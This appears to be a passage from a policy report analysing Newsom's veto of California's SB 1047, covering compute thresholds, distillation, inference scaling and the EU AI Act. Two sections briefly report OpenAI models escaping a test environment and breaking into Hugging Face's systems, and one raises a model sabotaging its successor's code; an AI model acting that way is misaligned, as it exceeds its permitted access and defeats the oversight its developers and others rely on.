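R1 and o1 exposed another weakness of training compute as a measure. Developers can improve a model's answers by letting it write out more steps for each question, or try several solutions and pick the best. This uses inference compute, the computing power needed to run a finished model, which doesn't count towards a training threshold. Every threshold regime that *Beyond Training* (2026) examined based its duties on training compute, and none based any on inference compute.

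The philosopher Toby Ord worked out what this could mean for thresholds in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). Research on the trade-off suggested that ten times more inference compute often helps as much as three to ten times more compute in pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. Ord turned this into a rule of thumb, in which each factor of ten counts as one order of magnitude:

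effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

If a model trained with 10^24 operations, a hundredth of SB 1047's threshold, is run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute, the rule gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. The model should then perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 operations (Ord rounds this to 10^27), which is well above the threshold.

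Ord noted that many methods of using extra compute at inference stop helping after a certain point, though he thought developers were pushing that point back quickly. Extra inference helps most with problems whose answers are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming, and much less with others. A user who runs a model with 100 times the usual compute can also run only a hundredth as many copies on the same chips, so someone who stole or downloaded a small model would still need a great deal of hardware to use it this way.

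Ord saw a serious problem with fixing the threshold by also counting inference compute, because it would then depend partly on how somebody used the model. He wrote that training thresholds aim to regulate "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects". As a possible compromise, he suggested covering every model above 10^26 operations, plus models above a lower threshold, such as 10^24, that developers had trained to benefit from heavy inference. Developers would still know before release whether the law applied, but the rule would be more complicated and more open to dispute.

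Software around a model can have similar effects. A company may connect several models with search tools and other programs, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that risk increasingly comes from this "scaffolding" and from the computing power used to run the system. This partly supports Newsom's view that size is a poor guide. It also makes it difficult for a developer to judge a model's danger by any method before customers have built things with it.

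Developers can give large models more inference compute too, so none of this shows that small models catch up with large ones. Arnold and Bernardo observed that models with more training compute tend to do better when given the same amount of inference compute.

### Distillation

A developer can also make a small model more capable by training it on the outputs of a larger one, a method called distillation. The compute used to train the larger model is not included in the small model's total.

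DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models by training existing open models, with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters, on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1. It reported that a 32-billion-parameter model trained this way beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several tests. In a comparison that bears directly on Newsom's claim, DeepSeek also trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model without any help from R1, using large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. The distilled version did considerably better, so much of its ability came from a large model that already existed.

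*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) found in experiments that distillation can be more efficient than ordinary training when a suitable teacher model already exists or will be used to train several students. A developer that would have to train a teacher for a single student is usually better off training the small model directly. The paper also warned that capable small models reduce the resources bad actors need, for example to produce targeted misinformation.

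Distillation therefore spreads dangerous abilities from large models to small ones, but usually after someone has paid to create those abilities in a large model. A rule aimed at large models thus has some value as an early warning, but it does little to contain the abilities afterwards if the developer has released the large model openly or lets outsiders collect its answers in bulk.

SB 1047 did not adequately address distillation, because a separate model trained on a covered model's answers did not count as a derivative of it. New York's legislature tried to close this gap in its own frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, which originally covered distilled models. According to the Center for Data Innovation, amendments in March 2026 replaced that provision and the law's $100 million cost floor with California's newer definition of a frontier model, which again uses a threshold of 10^26 operations.

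### Specialised models and the biological threshold

Newsom wrote of "smaller" and "specialised" models, and his claim is strongest for models that are both. A model trained on protein or DNA sequences rather than ordinary text can be powerful in its field with very little compute. EvolutionaryScale's ESM3, a protein model from 2024, took about 10^24 operations to train, a hundredth of SB 1047's threshold. Even Arnold and Bernardo, who defended compute as a measure, accepted that some specialised models were exceptions.

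The federal government had already addressed this exception when Newsom wrote his letter. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. ESM3's training used about ten times that lower threshold. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

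The biological threshold was still a size-based rule. A developer could tell before training whether it applied by checking the planned compute and the kind of data. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that the order contained two complementary definitions. One described the models of concern partly by their ability to perform tasks that pose serious risks to security or public health. The other set numerical thresholds, which were to apply until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions.

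SB 1047 could have copied the executive order's lower threshold for biological models, 10^23 operations, and Newsom could have asked for it. But at DeepSeek's cost per operation, a training run of that size costs about $170,000, which many university laboratories can afford. To use that threshold, California would have had to drop the bill's $100 million floor for biological models, and the rule would have covered the academics and small companies that the bill's supporters had promised to leave alone. The executive order required only reports, whereas SB 1047's audits and shutdown requirements would have been much harder to justify for a university research group.

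The lower threshold was also a precaution. The order's drafters judged that biological models might become dangerous at a smaller scale, but the threshold is not evidence that any had. A model that predicts the properties of proteins does not plan an attack or explain laboratory work to a beginner, as a general model might, so its danger depends more on the user's skills. Whether such models add more to the risk than the best general models is still an open question, and this evidence does not establish that small specialised models are "even more dangerous".

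### Anthropic's disclosure

Until late 2026, most estimates of how much compute leading American companies used were outsiders' guesses. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He added that public estimates had typically been too high and that recent growth in capabilities had come mainly from algorithmic progress.

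According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as pre-training. A company could otherwise have reported a low number by leaving out reinforcement learning, which has become a large part of training.

SB 1047's initial threshold of 10^26 operations would have missed most of the 2026 models from Anthropic, one of the companies the bill was meant to regulate. SB 53 uses the same threshold and has the same weakness. R1 was already evidence that a cheaper model could come close to the frontier, but Anthropic's models were among those at the frontier.

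The word "most" allows for important exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter who replied to backslashN, pointed out that the statement was consistent with Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 operations. He guessed that Fable 5.0 had needed about 3 × 10^26, and that newer methods would achieve the same capability with about 10^26. If so, the threshold would still have covered the most capable models of the year. But Nesov had also guessed about 3 × 10^26 for some of the Opus models that he now thinks were below the threshold, so his Fable estimate may also be too high.

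Kaplan still described compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Companies use it for final training runs and for the thousands of experiments that produce more efficient methods. A company's total compute may therefore be a good guide to how advanced its models are, even if the compute used to train any one model is not.

Kaplan discussed a different measure, pre-training loss. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on this loss, and not cross each limit until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models. Loss has an advantage over compute because a more efficient training method produces a lower loss. But Kaplan warned that pre-training loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A legal threshold based on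 loss would not account for much of what makes a modern model capable, and outsiders would find loss harder to check than total compute.

### Small models against the best of the day

That thresholds go stale is now beyond serious doubt. Whether small models are as dangerous as the best models of the same day is a separate matter, and Ho and colleagues' capability scores offer one way to test it. OpenAI has often sold a large model beside a smaller, cheaper "mini" version. Ho and colleagues also estimated that the best models improve by about 0.55 points a year, which makes it possible to express each gap in months of progress:

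| Larger model | Smaller model | Gap in points | Gap in months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: 1.77 | GPT-4o-mini: 1.66 | 0.11 | 2.4 |
| o1-high: 2.28 | o1-mini-high: 2.16 | 0.12 | 2.6 |
| o3-high: 2.51 | o4-mini-high: 2.47 | 0.04 | 0.9 |

The larger model scores higher in every pair, but never by much, and the smallest gap may be within the margin of error. OpenAI does not publish the training compute of these models, so the pairs show only that a smaller model can come close. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model, also scored 1.66, slightly above the 1.60 of the original GPT-4, which was OpenAI's flagship when it came out 16 months earlier, in March 2023.

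Smaller models sometimes score higher than larger ones. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI called its largest model at its release in February 2025, scored 2.09. OpenAI's o3-mini, released a month earlier, scored 2.29 at its high setting, level with the full o1. For a few months, a small model was about as good as anything OpenAI sold, because the company had trained it to reason at length and had not done the same with GPT-4.5. This is the best evidence for the stronger version of Newsom's claim, but it comes from a period when a new training method was spreading unevenly. OpenAI had already built o3, a larger model, which took the lead in April.

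These scores measure general ability, and danger could follow a different pattern. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, two advanced OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment in July 2026 and then broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills at the time, with their usual safety restrictions reduced or switched off. The incident fits the view that new dangers appear first in the most capable systems. But it is weak evidence that smaller models are safe, because companies test their most advanced models hardest and are more likely to find problems there.

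Efficiency gains are also available to everyone. A method that lets a startup match last year's best model lets a large company build a better one this year, so these gains alone do not let startups catch up. They do shorten the time during which only large companies have a given capability. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, Nesov's guess for Fable 5.0. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, developers could reproduce that capability below SB 1047's threshold in a little over seven months.

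The evidence so far supports a modest version of Newsom's prediction. Small general models usually trail the best ones by months, though they occasionally match them on tests, and specialised biological models may be an exception. But a model that can help a beginner carry out a mass-casualty attack is dangerous even if many other models are more capable. A small model in 2026 can be as dangerous as the large models the Legislature had in mind in 2024, and a law with an unchanged threshold would not cover it.

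### Whether updating would have been enough

A fixed threshold can also become too broad. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26, assuming that training runs keep growing. Many of these models would by then be far behind the frontier, and the law would burden their developers for little benefit. The same threshold may miss new models because efficiency gains let developers train them with fewer operations.

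Kumar and Manning also examined thresholds that move with the frontier, such as one covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the computing power used in the largest training run to date. They forecast that such a rule would capture a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year. It would suit a law concerned with unfamiliar new abilities, but would work less well for a law against mass-casualty weapons, because it would stop covering older models as the frontier moved on, even if they were still dangerous.

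Arnold and Bernardo recommended pairing compute with capability tests, and thought regular updating was perhaps the most important part of any AI law. They criticised SB 1047 for having no way to update its thresholds except to adjust for inflation. That was true only of the cost thresholds, since the bill required a state agency to revise the compute thresholds every year.

The $100 million cost floor would have limited how many more models the agency could cover by lowering the compute threshold. DeepSeek paid about $1.70 for every 10^18 operations. At that price, $100 million buys about 6 × 10^25 operations, so lowering the threshold below that level would have covered no more models. If the price of computing then halved, $100 million would buy about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and the agency could not have covered any of the Claude models that Kaplan described as using less than 10^26, however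 low it set the threshold.

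## Judging AI by its use: high-risk settings, critical decisions and sensitive data

In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 ignored whether a system operates in "high-risk environments", involves "critical decision-making" or uses "sensitive data". He did not define these terms. He joined them with "or", so presumably a system would need to meet only one of them to deserve attention.

The three criteria concern where people use a system, what they do with its output, and what information goes into it. Software that ranks patients in an emergency department meets all three. None of the criteria depends on training compute, and nobody can apply them until someone has decided what the system is for.

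All three criteria are familiar from use-based regulation. The best-known example is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force two months before the veto. Newsom did not mention the Act, but it shows how lawmakers can turn his criteria into rules.

### High-risk uses in the EU AI Act

A system can be "high-risk" under the EU AI Act because it is part of a product that already needs an independent safety check under EU law, as many medical devices do, or because its use is listed in the Act's *Annex III*. The list covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, justice and elections. It includes software for filtering job applications, judging creditworthiness, and deciding which emergency patients to see first.

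The Act focuses on a system's intended purpose, meaning the use its provider describes in instructions, advertising and technical documents. The provider is usually the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. Providers of high-risk systems must meet requirements that address problems such as bias, inaccuracy, weak security and lack of transparency.

Newsom's first criterion, high-risk settings, corresponds to the EU AI Act's lists of products and areas. His second, critical decisions, is close to a test the Act uses to narrow those lists. *High-risk AI systems*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, explains that a listed system can fall outside the high-risk category if, for example, it does not significantly affect the outcome of a decision.

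Without such a test, use-based rules would also cover "basic functions". Software that schedules job interviews is used in hiring, a sensitive area, but it doesn't choose anyone. In its draft examples for employers, the European Commission exempts interview schedulers and tools that only file CVs in a searchable database. It treats software that ranks candidates as high-risk, even if recruiters can overrule it, because the scores are a main input to their decision. A tool that helps an applicant tailor a CV to a vacancy is outside the category altogether, even if it uses the same underlying model as the employer's software.

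These distinctions are sensible, but somebody has to make them for every product. A provider that relies on an exemption must still register its system in an EU database, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026).

Sensitive data fits the AI Act's approach less well. The idea comes from privacy law, which gives extra protection to information about matters such as health, religion and ethnic origin. The Act does not classify a system as high-risk merely because it handles such information. Only one entry on its list of high-risk uses, which covers sorting people using biometric data, depends on sensitive attributes as such.

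The Act allows some companies to process sensitive data, under strict safeguards, to find and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended this permission to more companies and systems. An employer may need to know applicants' ethnicity to check whether a résumé screener treats one group worse than another. A law that treated any use of sensitive data as a sign of danger could discourage that check. Linklaters noted that Newsom had just signed a bill confirming that California's privacy law covers personal information stored by AI systems.

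### A compute threshold in the same law

The AI Act also regulates general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. All providers have some duties, mostly to document their work. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that it does if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and it must update the threshold when technical progress requires it. A passage in the EU AI Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, calls for benchmarks to supplement the compute threshold.

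The EU's size-based rule is more flexible than SB 1047's. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about a third of the compute set as the EU's threshold, so the presumption would not have applied to it, but the Commission could still have designated it. SB 1047 gave California's agency no such power. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also explains that the EU uses compute to find the most advanced models, which at the time came from only a handful of companies.

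The AI Act can apply both kinds of rule because it distinguishes models from systems. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 97*, a model becomes a system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. The high-risk rules apply to systems, and the compute threshold applies to models. A company that builds its own very large model into its own hiring software has to comply with both.

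### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk uses but left those for general-purpose models alone:

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | In force since 2 August 2025 |
| The EU AI Office's enforcement powers | 2 August 2026 | In force since 2 August 2026 |
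| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

As of December 2026, the EU can enforce its rules on the largest models, but the high-risk rules will not apply to a company selling hiring software for another year. Even then, a provider can generally keep selling a product already on the market without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design.

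In the Omnibus, the European Union blamed the delay on late technical standards and guidance, and on member states that were slow to set up the responsible authorities. A use-based law requires standards of good practice for hiring, policing, education and many other fields, and people to check that they are met. The EU's rules for the most advanced models apply to far fewer companies. The delay is evidence against treating use-based rules as the simpler option, though it doesn't show that they can't work. Lobbying may also have played a part, since Cooley reports that industry and member states had both raised concerns.

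A list of uses can go out of date, just as a compute threshold can. The original Act had no specific ban on apps that make fake nude pictures of real people. Legislators added one in the Omnibus after such apps spread, and it took effect on 2 December 2026. The Commission can add high-risk uses to Annex III without a new act of parliament, and the Act provides for a yearly review of the list.

### The argument from context

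The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published an early case for judging AI by its context in March 2024, six months before the veto. Their essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, is now on the site of their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They argued that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it.

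Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email may say only that a project is due and that the reader should click to see the details. The web page behind the link makes the email malicious, but that page is not shown to the model that writes the email. To reliably stop a model from writing phishing emails, a developer would have to stop it from writing any emails, which would also block marketing and ordinary office work.

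They applied the same reasoning to biological weapons. Most questions an attacker might ask are about general biology, so a model that could never help an attacker would have to refuse all bioengineering work. They also thought that the hardest steps, such as obtaining materials and growing dangerous organisms without becoming infected, took place outside the model. On disinformation, they pointed out that a propagandist can ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards.

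Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that most defences against misuse should go where the attacks arrive. Email filters and lists of blocked web addresses catch phishing whether a person or a machine wrote it. They also criticised policymakers for seeking a compute threshold without a meaningful basis for choosing one, and thought policymakers had settled on 10^26 "rather arbitrarily".

This supports Newsom's objection to using compute better than it supports his three criteria. A criminal who sends a million phishing emails isn't working in a regulated setting or making a critical decision about anyone, and may need no data more sensitive than a list of addresses. No entry in Annex III covers phishing. The essay's remedies are filters, monitoring by the companies that host models, and outside experts who probe the most advanced models to warn early of new kinds of attack. Someone has to decide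 which models are the most advanced, and training compute is one way to make a first selection.

The authors' claim was mainly about misuse, and they thought it applied less strongly to problems such as accidents and bias. They made exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, and wanted developers to train models to refuse to produce it. Their view of biological weapons depends on how much a model can help with the practical steps, and that may change as models improve.

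### Dangers before or without a regulated use

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied that the essay's title was too sweeping. O'Keefe argued that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its deployment, so blanket statements for or against either are unhelpful. Korzekwa (2023) had earlier complained, in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, that many proposed rules did not address the realities of creating powerful AI safely.

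Theft is the clearest case of a risk that rules based on use can miss. If someone steals a powerful model's weights before its release, nobody has yet deployed it in a hospital or used it to decide on a loan, and the thief will not register it with a regulator. Only the developer can prevent the theft, and it has to secure its computers before the weights exist. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), as recorded in AGORA, would have required developers to protect covered models from before training began, even against "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled attackers with significant resources.

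A company can also use a powerful model internally without selling it. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) describes autonomous AI research as one of the most consequential ways a developer can use such a model. A model that writes much of the code for its successor could introduce a flaw or a hidden instruction, and no customer or sector regulator would be able to notice.

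Some dangers appear even earlier, during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI models being evaluated for their hacking skills broke out of a test environment and then into part of Hugging Face's systems. None of Newsom's criteria clearly describes that situation. SB 1047's main pre-release assessment would not have applied either, because the bill allowed developers to evaluate a model before completing that assessment. But the bill's pre-training duties would already have applied to any model above its thresholds.

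The third case is misuse by someone who ignores the rules. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains that the AI Act defines foreseeable misuse as outside a system's intended purpose. A chemistry assistant is therefore not classified as high-risk simply because a terrorist might find it useful. SB 1047 would have addressed such misuse by requiring developers to test for critical harms and to account for later changes to the model, including the removal of its safeguards.

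The EU's ban on fake nude images shows that a rule about use may also need measures at the model level. It covers apps made to produce such images, and other systems that can foreseeably produce them and lack adequate safeguards. The Omnibus mentions refusal training and output filters as possible safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor had accepted a similar measure. A model can't tell whether the person in a requested picture has consented, so they thought it acceptable for models to refuse to make any nude images. They didn't think it acceptable for models to refuse to write any emails.

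These cases justify duties for developers, but they do not establish that training compute should determine which developers have those duties. A stolen model is dangerous because of what it can do, so a smaller model that can do the same needs the same protection. A law could identify both by testing their capabilities. The practical advantage of compute is that a developer knows the figure before training, when it still has time to set up security.

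### Four test systems

Four imaginary systems show how the approaches differ. The first is a résumé screener built on a model with a billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens using 6 × 10^21 operations. The second is a hospital triage tool built on an open model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens using 6.3 × 10^24 operations. The third is a general chatbot that somebody uses for recipes, and the fourth is a model that only its developer uses. The last two each took 3 × 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train.

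| System | SB 1047 | The veto's criteria | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small résumé screener | Not covered | Critical decision, often sensitive data | High-risk use |
| Triage tool on a mid-sized open model | Not covered | All three | High-risk use |
| Very large chatbot used for recipes | Covered | None, for most recipes | Model duties, and possibly high-risk duties |
| Very large model used only by its developer | Covered | Usually none | Disputed |

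The résumé screener is below SB 1047's size threshold by a factor of more than 16,000, so the bill would not have covered it. If the software marks down applicants with gaps in their employment, thousands of people could lose interviews, many of them parents or people who have been ill. The veto's criteria cover the screener because hiring is a critical decision. Under the AI Act, the provider would have to address the risk of bias once the high-risk rules apply.

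The open model behind the triage tool falls below both SB 1047's threshold and the EU's. Fine-tuning it on hospital records would not have brought it under SB 1047's fine-tuning rule, which applied only to models that were already covered. The tool easily meets the veto's criteria. The AI Act also covers it, since the European Commission's *Essential Services* lists software that prioritises emergency patients as high-risk even if it makes no diagnosis. If the tool did make diagnoses, it would probably count as a medical device, and the later deadline of August 2028 could apply.

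The use-based approach also puts the duty on the company better placed to meet it. The developer of a general open model may not know that a hospital is using it, while the company that turns the model into a triage tool knows which patients the tool is for and can compare its rankings with doctors' decisions. Even if that company had started from a model large enough for SB 1047 to cover, the bill's tests for weapons and cyberattacks would not have revealed that the tool underrated chest pain in women.

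A recipe chatbot is the best example for Newsom's objection that SB 1047 applied stringent standards to basic functions. The bill would have covered the large model behind it, although a request for a lentil soup recipe involves no high-risk setting, critical decision or sensitive data. But another user may ask the same model for help with a cyberattack, and the harmless requests of most users don't protect against that.

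It is also hard to classify a chatbot by what people ask it. Someone who mentions diabetes while asking for a dessert has given it health data, so the sensitive-data criterion could begin to apply halfway through a conversation. The AI Act avoids this by classifying systems according to the use their provider intends. But under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. The guidelines are still a draft and will not be binding, but they suggest that a use-based law can cover a general chatbot because of its breadth, while leaving out one that a supermarket sells only for recipes.

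SB 1047 would have covered an internal model before training began and given its developer nearly the same duties as for a model on sale. The veto's criteria would usually miss an internal model. Lawmakers could try to fix this by adding AI research to a list of high-risk uses, but they would then have to limit the rule by model size or capability. Otherwise, it would apply to every student who uses a small coding assistant in a machine-learning project.

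The AI Act is unclear on whether it covers models that a company uses only internally. The preamble, in Mishcon de Reya's copy, exempts a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But the next sentence says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Apollo Research considered both sides and called the question open, though it leaned towards covering most internal use. It read the Act's exception for scientific research narrowly, so a model that helps to develop commercial products would not qualify. SB 53, by contrast, expressly mentions internal use.

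### Different harms need different scopes

SB 1047 would have covered the two large models but not the two systems whose everyday mistakes could lose someone a job or delay their treatment. The veto's criteria do nearly the opposite. A legislature that cares about both kinds of harm needs rules based on model size as well as rules based on use.

In April 2025, Arnold and Bernardo argued to Newsom's experts that lawmakers should decide the scope of policies on discrimination and on cybersecurity threats separately, because the two involve different systems, companies and trade-offs. They also thought foundation models deserved their own rules, because the models' risks and benefits do not fit neatly into sectors such as health or finance.

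The test systems show the problem with using a single scope for different AI laws. A law against biased hiring that applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations would exempt the résumé screener and almost every product like it. If a law on weapons and cyberattacks applied only to AI used in hiring, in medicine or with sensitive data, the résumé screener's maker would have to test whether its billion-parameter model could help someone make a nerve agent, while the developer of the powerful internal model would not have to test anything.

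The economics differ too. Arnold and Bernardo suggested that lawmakers might worry more about slowing innovation in a field such as healthcare, where many startups are trying new uses and face a high risk of lawsuits. Frontier development, by contrast, involves a few large, well-funded companies. An annual audit that would be a minor expense for one of them could use up much of a startup's budget.

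The two approaches can still compete for legislators' time and regulators' money, and a company that builds a high-risk product on its own very large model has to comply with both. Arnold and Bernardo recommended reducing such burdens with lighter duties for some developers and with later exemptions, for instance for a model that had been in use for months without materially contributing to a particular risk. Such an exemption would have addressed Newsom's complaint about basic functions without making coverage depend on his three criteria. The developer would still have tested the model before release, when nobody yet knew whether people would use it for basic tasks or harmful ones.

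## Whether the veto asked for a law covering more kinds of harm

Lawmakers can widen an AI law in two ways. They can keep the same harms but cover more systems, for instance by extending SB 1047 to small models that could help someone make a nerve agent. They can also add harms, such as biased hiring or leaked medical files. Newsom could have been asking for either when he complained about high-risk settings, critical decisions and sensitive data. There are three main ways to read his complaint.

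The everyday-harms reading is that Newsom wanted the law to deal with unfair decisions and the misuse of personal data. Fortune came closest to this reading when it reported that he wanted a future bill limited to his three criteria.

On one reading, Newsom accepted SB 1047's focus on catastrophic harm and wanted a law that targeted that harm more precisely. His office described the veto in roughly these terms the day he issued it.

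On the political reading, Newsom used the argument about scope mainly as a publicly acceptable reason to veto a bill that the technology industry and leading Democrats opposed. In *CAIP Condemns Governor Newsom’s Veto of Critical AI Regulation Bill* (2024), the Center for AI Policy accused him of putting "corporate interests and Big Tech over public safety and common sense".

The everyday-harms and catastrophe readings differ on what Newsom asked for. The political reading is about why he vetoed the bill, so it could be true alongside either.

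### The wording of the message

Newsom opened his letter by describing SB 1047 as a set of safeguards "to prevent catastrophic harm". He later wrote that ways of "addressing the risk of catastrophic harm" were changing quickly. He did not mention discrimination, hiring or lending in the letter.

Newsom did mention current risks, including deepfakes, threats to online privacy and disruption in the workforce, but in connection with other bills. He thanked the Legislature for "several thoughtful proposals" about these risks, and near the end he credited more than a dozen bills he had just signed with "regulating specific, known risks". This suggests he wanted narrow bills to cover the known risks and a better version of SB 1047 to cover catastrophes. He was plainly proud of the separate bills, though he would have had reason to complain about having so many if he had wanted one law for everything.

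Newsom's list of current risks partly overlapped with SB 1047's critical harms, since both included threats to critical infrastructure.

Newsom's phrases "real threats", "actual threats" and "demonstrable risks" are harder to interpret. He was more likely contrasting studied risks with unstudied ones than hinting that only everyday harms are real. He rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and his example of good work on demonstrable risks was the US AI Safety Institute's guidance on national security, which has little to do with everyday harms such as unfair hiring. Someone who regards AI catastrophes as science fiction could still take the phrases as that hint, and Lofgren and Eshoo had drawn much the same contrast between everyday harms and catastrophes in their letter against the bill.

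The sentence containing the three criteria is the best evidence for the everyday-harms reading. The catastrophe reading can explain only part of it. A "high-risk environment" might be a power station, and a "critical decision" might be when to cut off a city's electricity. A small model running a water-treatment plant could cause a disaster, but SB 1047 would not have covered it. Newsom was thinking about such systems at the time. According to the Office of the Governor of California, the state's emergency agency was already working with frontier AI companies to study AI risks to the energy network, and he ordered it to study risks to water next and then communications.

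"Sensitive data" does not fit this explanation, because a model can help with a cyberattack or a weapon without using anyone's medical records. Newsom may have meant something like data on dangerous viruses, but nothing in the letter supports that reading.

The announcement from Newsom's office called for a "flexible, comprehensive solution to curbing the potential catastrophic risks". "Comprehensive" here refers to coverage of catastrophic risks, which could mean covering more systems but does not mean covering more kinds of harm.

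### What he had already signed

Newsom had just signed at least one bill related to each of his three criteria, though he did not pair them up himself:

| Concern in the veto message | Bill signed in September 2024 | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk settings | SB 896 | The state must analyse threats that generative AI poses to critical infrastructure |
| Critical decisions | SB 1120 | Health insurers that use AI to review treatment must consider the patient's own circumstances, and the software may not replace a health care provider's decision |
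| Sensitive data | AB 1008 | California's privacy law covers personal information stored by AI systems |

None of these laws depends on model size. Under SB 1120, an insurer has the same duties whether it reviews claims with a small program or the largest model on the market. Another bill on the list, AB 3030, requires certain health care providers to tell patients when generative AI has written a message about their care.

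By signing these bills, Newsom showed that he was willing to regulate some everyday harms. This makes his complaint about SB 1047 rather odd. If insurance decisions and personal data belonged in separate bills, a bill about catastrophes was right to leave them out. This slightly supports the political reading, because a governor looking for objections might add one that did not fit the rest of his approach.

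Newsom's office said he had signed 17 AI bills, but its own list has 18, and MultiState's *California’s Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047* also gives 18. None of them set general rules for automated decisions about jobs, housing or loans, which left a large gap in the law. Perhaps Newsom was referring to this gap. If so, he would probably have welcomed later attempts to fill it.

His request to the experts does not suggest that he had the gap in mind. He asked Li, Cuéllar and Chayes for an analysis of "frontier models and their capabilities and attendant risks", and they called the result a report on frontier AI policy. He did not ask them how to regulate hiring software and medical tools alongside frontier models. In the same announcement, his office gave AI in the workplace to a different group, promising to have academics bring together labour representatives and businesses to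 discuss it.

### The letter to the privacy agency

The first good test of whether the veto asked for a broader law came seven months later. The California Privacy Protection Agency, which enforces the state's privacy law, was drafting rules on "automated decision-making technology". The draft would have required businesses to assess and report privacy risks and to give consumers more control over how automated systems used their personal data. It covered ground close to two of Newsom's criteria, critical decisions and sensitive data, and would have applied regardless of model size.

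In a letter that Fisher Phillips' *Battle Over California's Proposed AI Rules* dates to 23 April 2025, Newsom asked the state privacy agency to do less. *Newsom Signals to California Privacy Watchdog That He's on Big Tech's Side*, based on a copy KQED obtained, quotes his warning that the rules "could create significant unintended consequences and impose substantial costs" and his view that the agency could fulfil its obligations "without venturing into areas beyond its mandate". According to Politico's account of the letter, quoted in *Californians Deserve Better Than Newsom's DOGE But Better* by the privacy group EPIC, he feared for California's "enduring dominance in technological innovation".

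The agency then narrowed the draft. Route Fifty's *California regulator weakens AI rules* (2025) reported that the new version kept some protections for fully automated decisions in areas such as lending, housing and health care. EPIC complained that behavioural advertising, which targets people based on their online activity, no longer required a risk assessment.

Newsom was only one cause of the retreat. Route Fifty also reported that businesses and their representatives had supplied 90 percent of the comments on the draft before the agency held listening sessions. At a meeting about three weeks before KQED's article, the board member Alastair Mactaggart had worried that companies would overwhelm the agency's small staff with lawsuits. Still, the letter is clear enough about what Newsom wanted.

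This is strong evidence against the everyday-harms reading. Newsom had faulted SB 1047 for ignoring important decisions and personal data, yet he wanted California's draft rules on both cut back. His best defence rests on the agency's mandate, since he may have thought that elected legislators should write such rules instead of an agency that voters had set up to protect privacy. Within months, the Legislature gave him a chance to show this.

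### The vetoes of October 2025

SB 7, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, dealt with software that helps employers make decisions about workers. It would have required employers to notify workers before using the software. It would also have barred employers from relying on the software alone to discipline or dismiss someone, or to deactivate an account that a worker needs to get jobs. Workers could have asked for the data behind such decisions.

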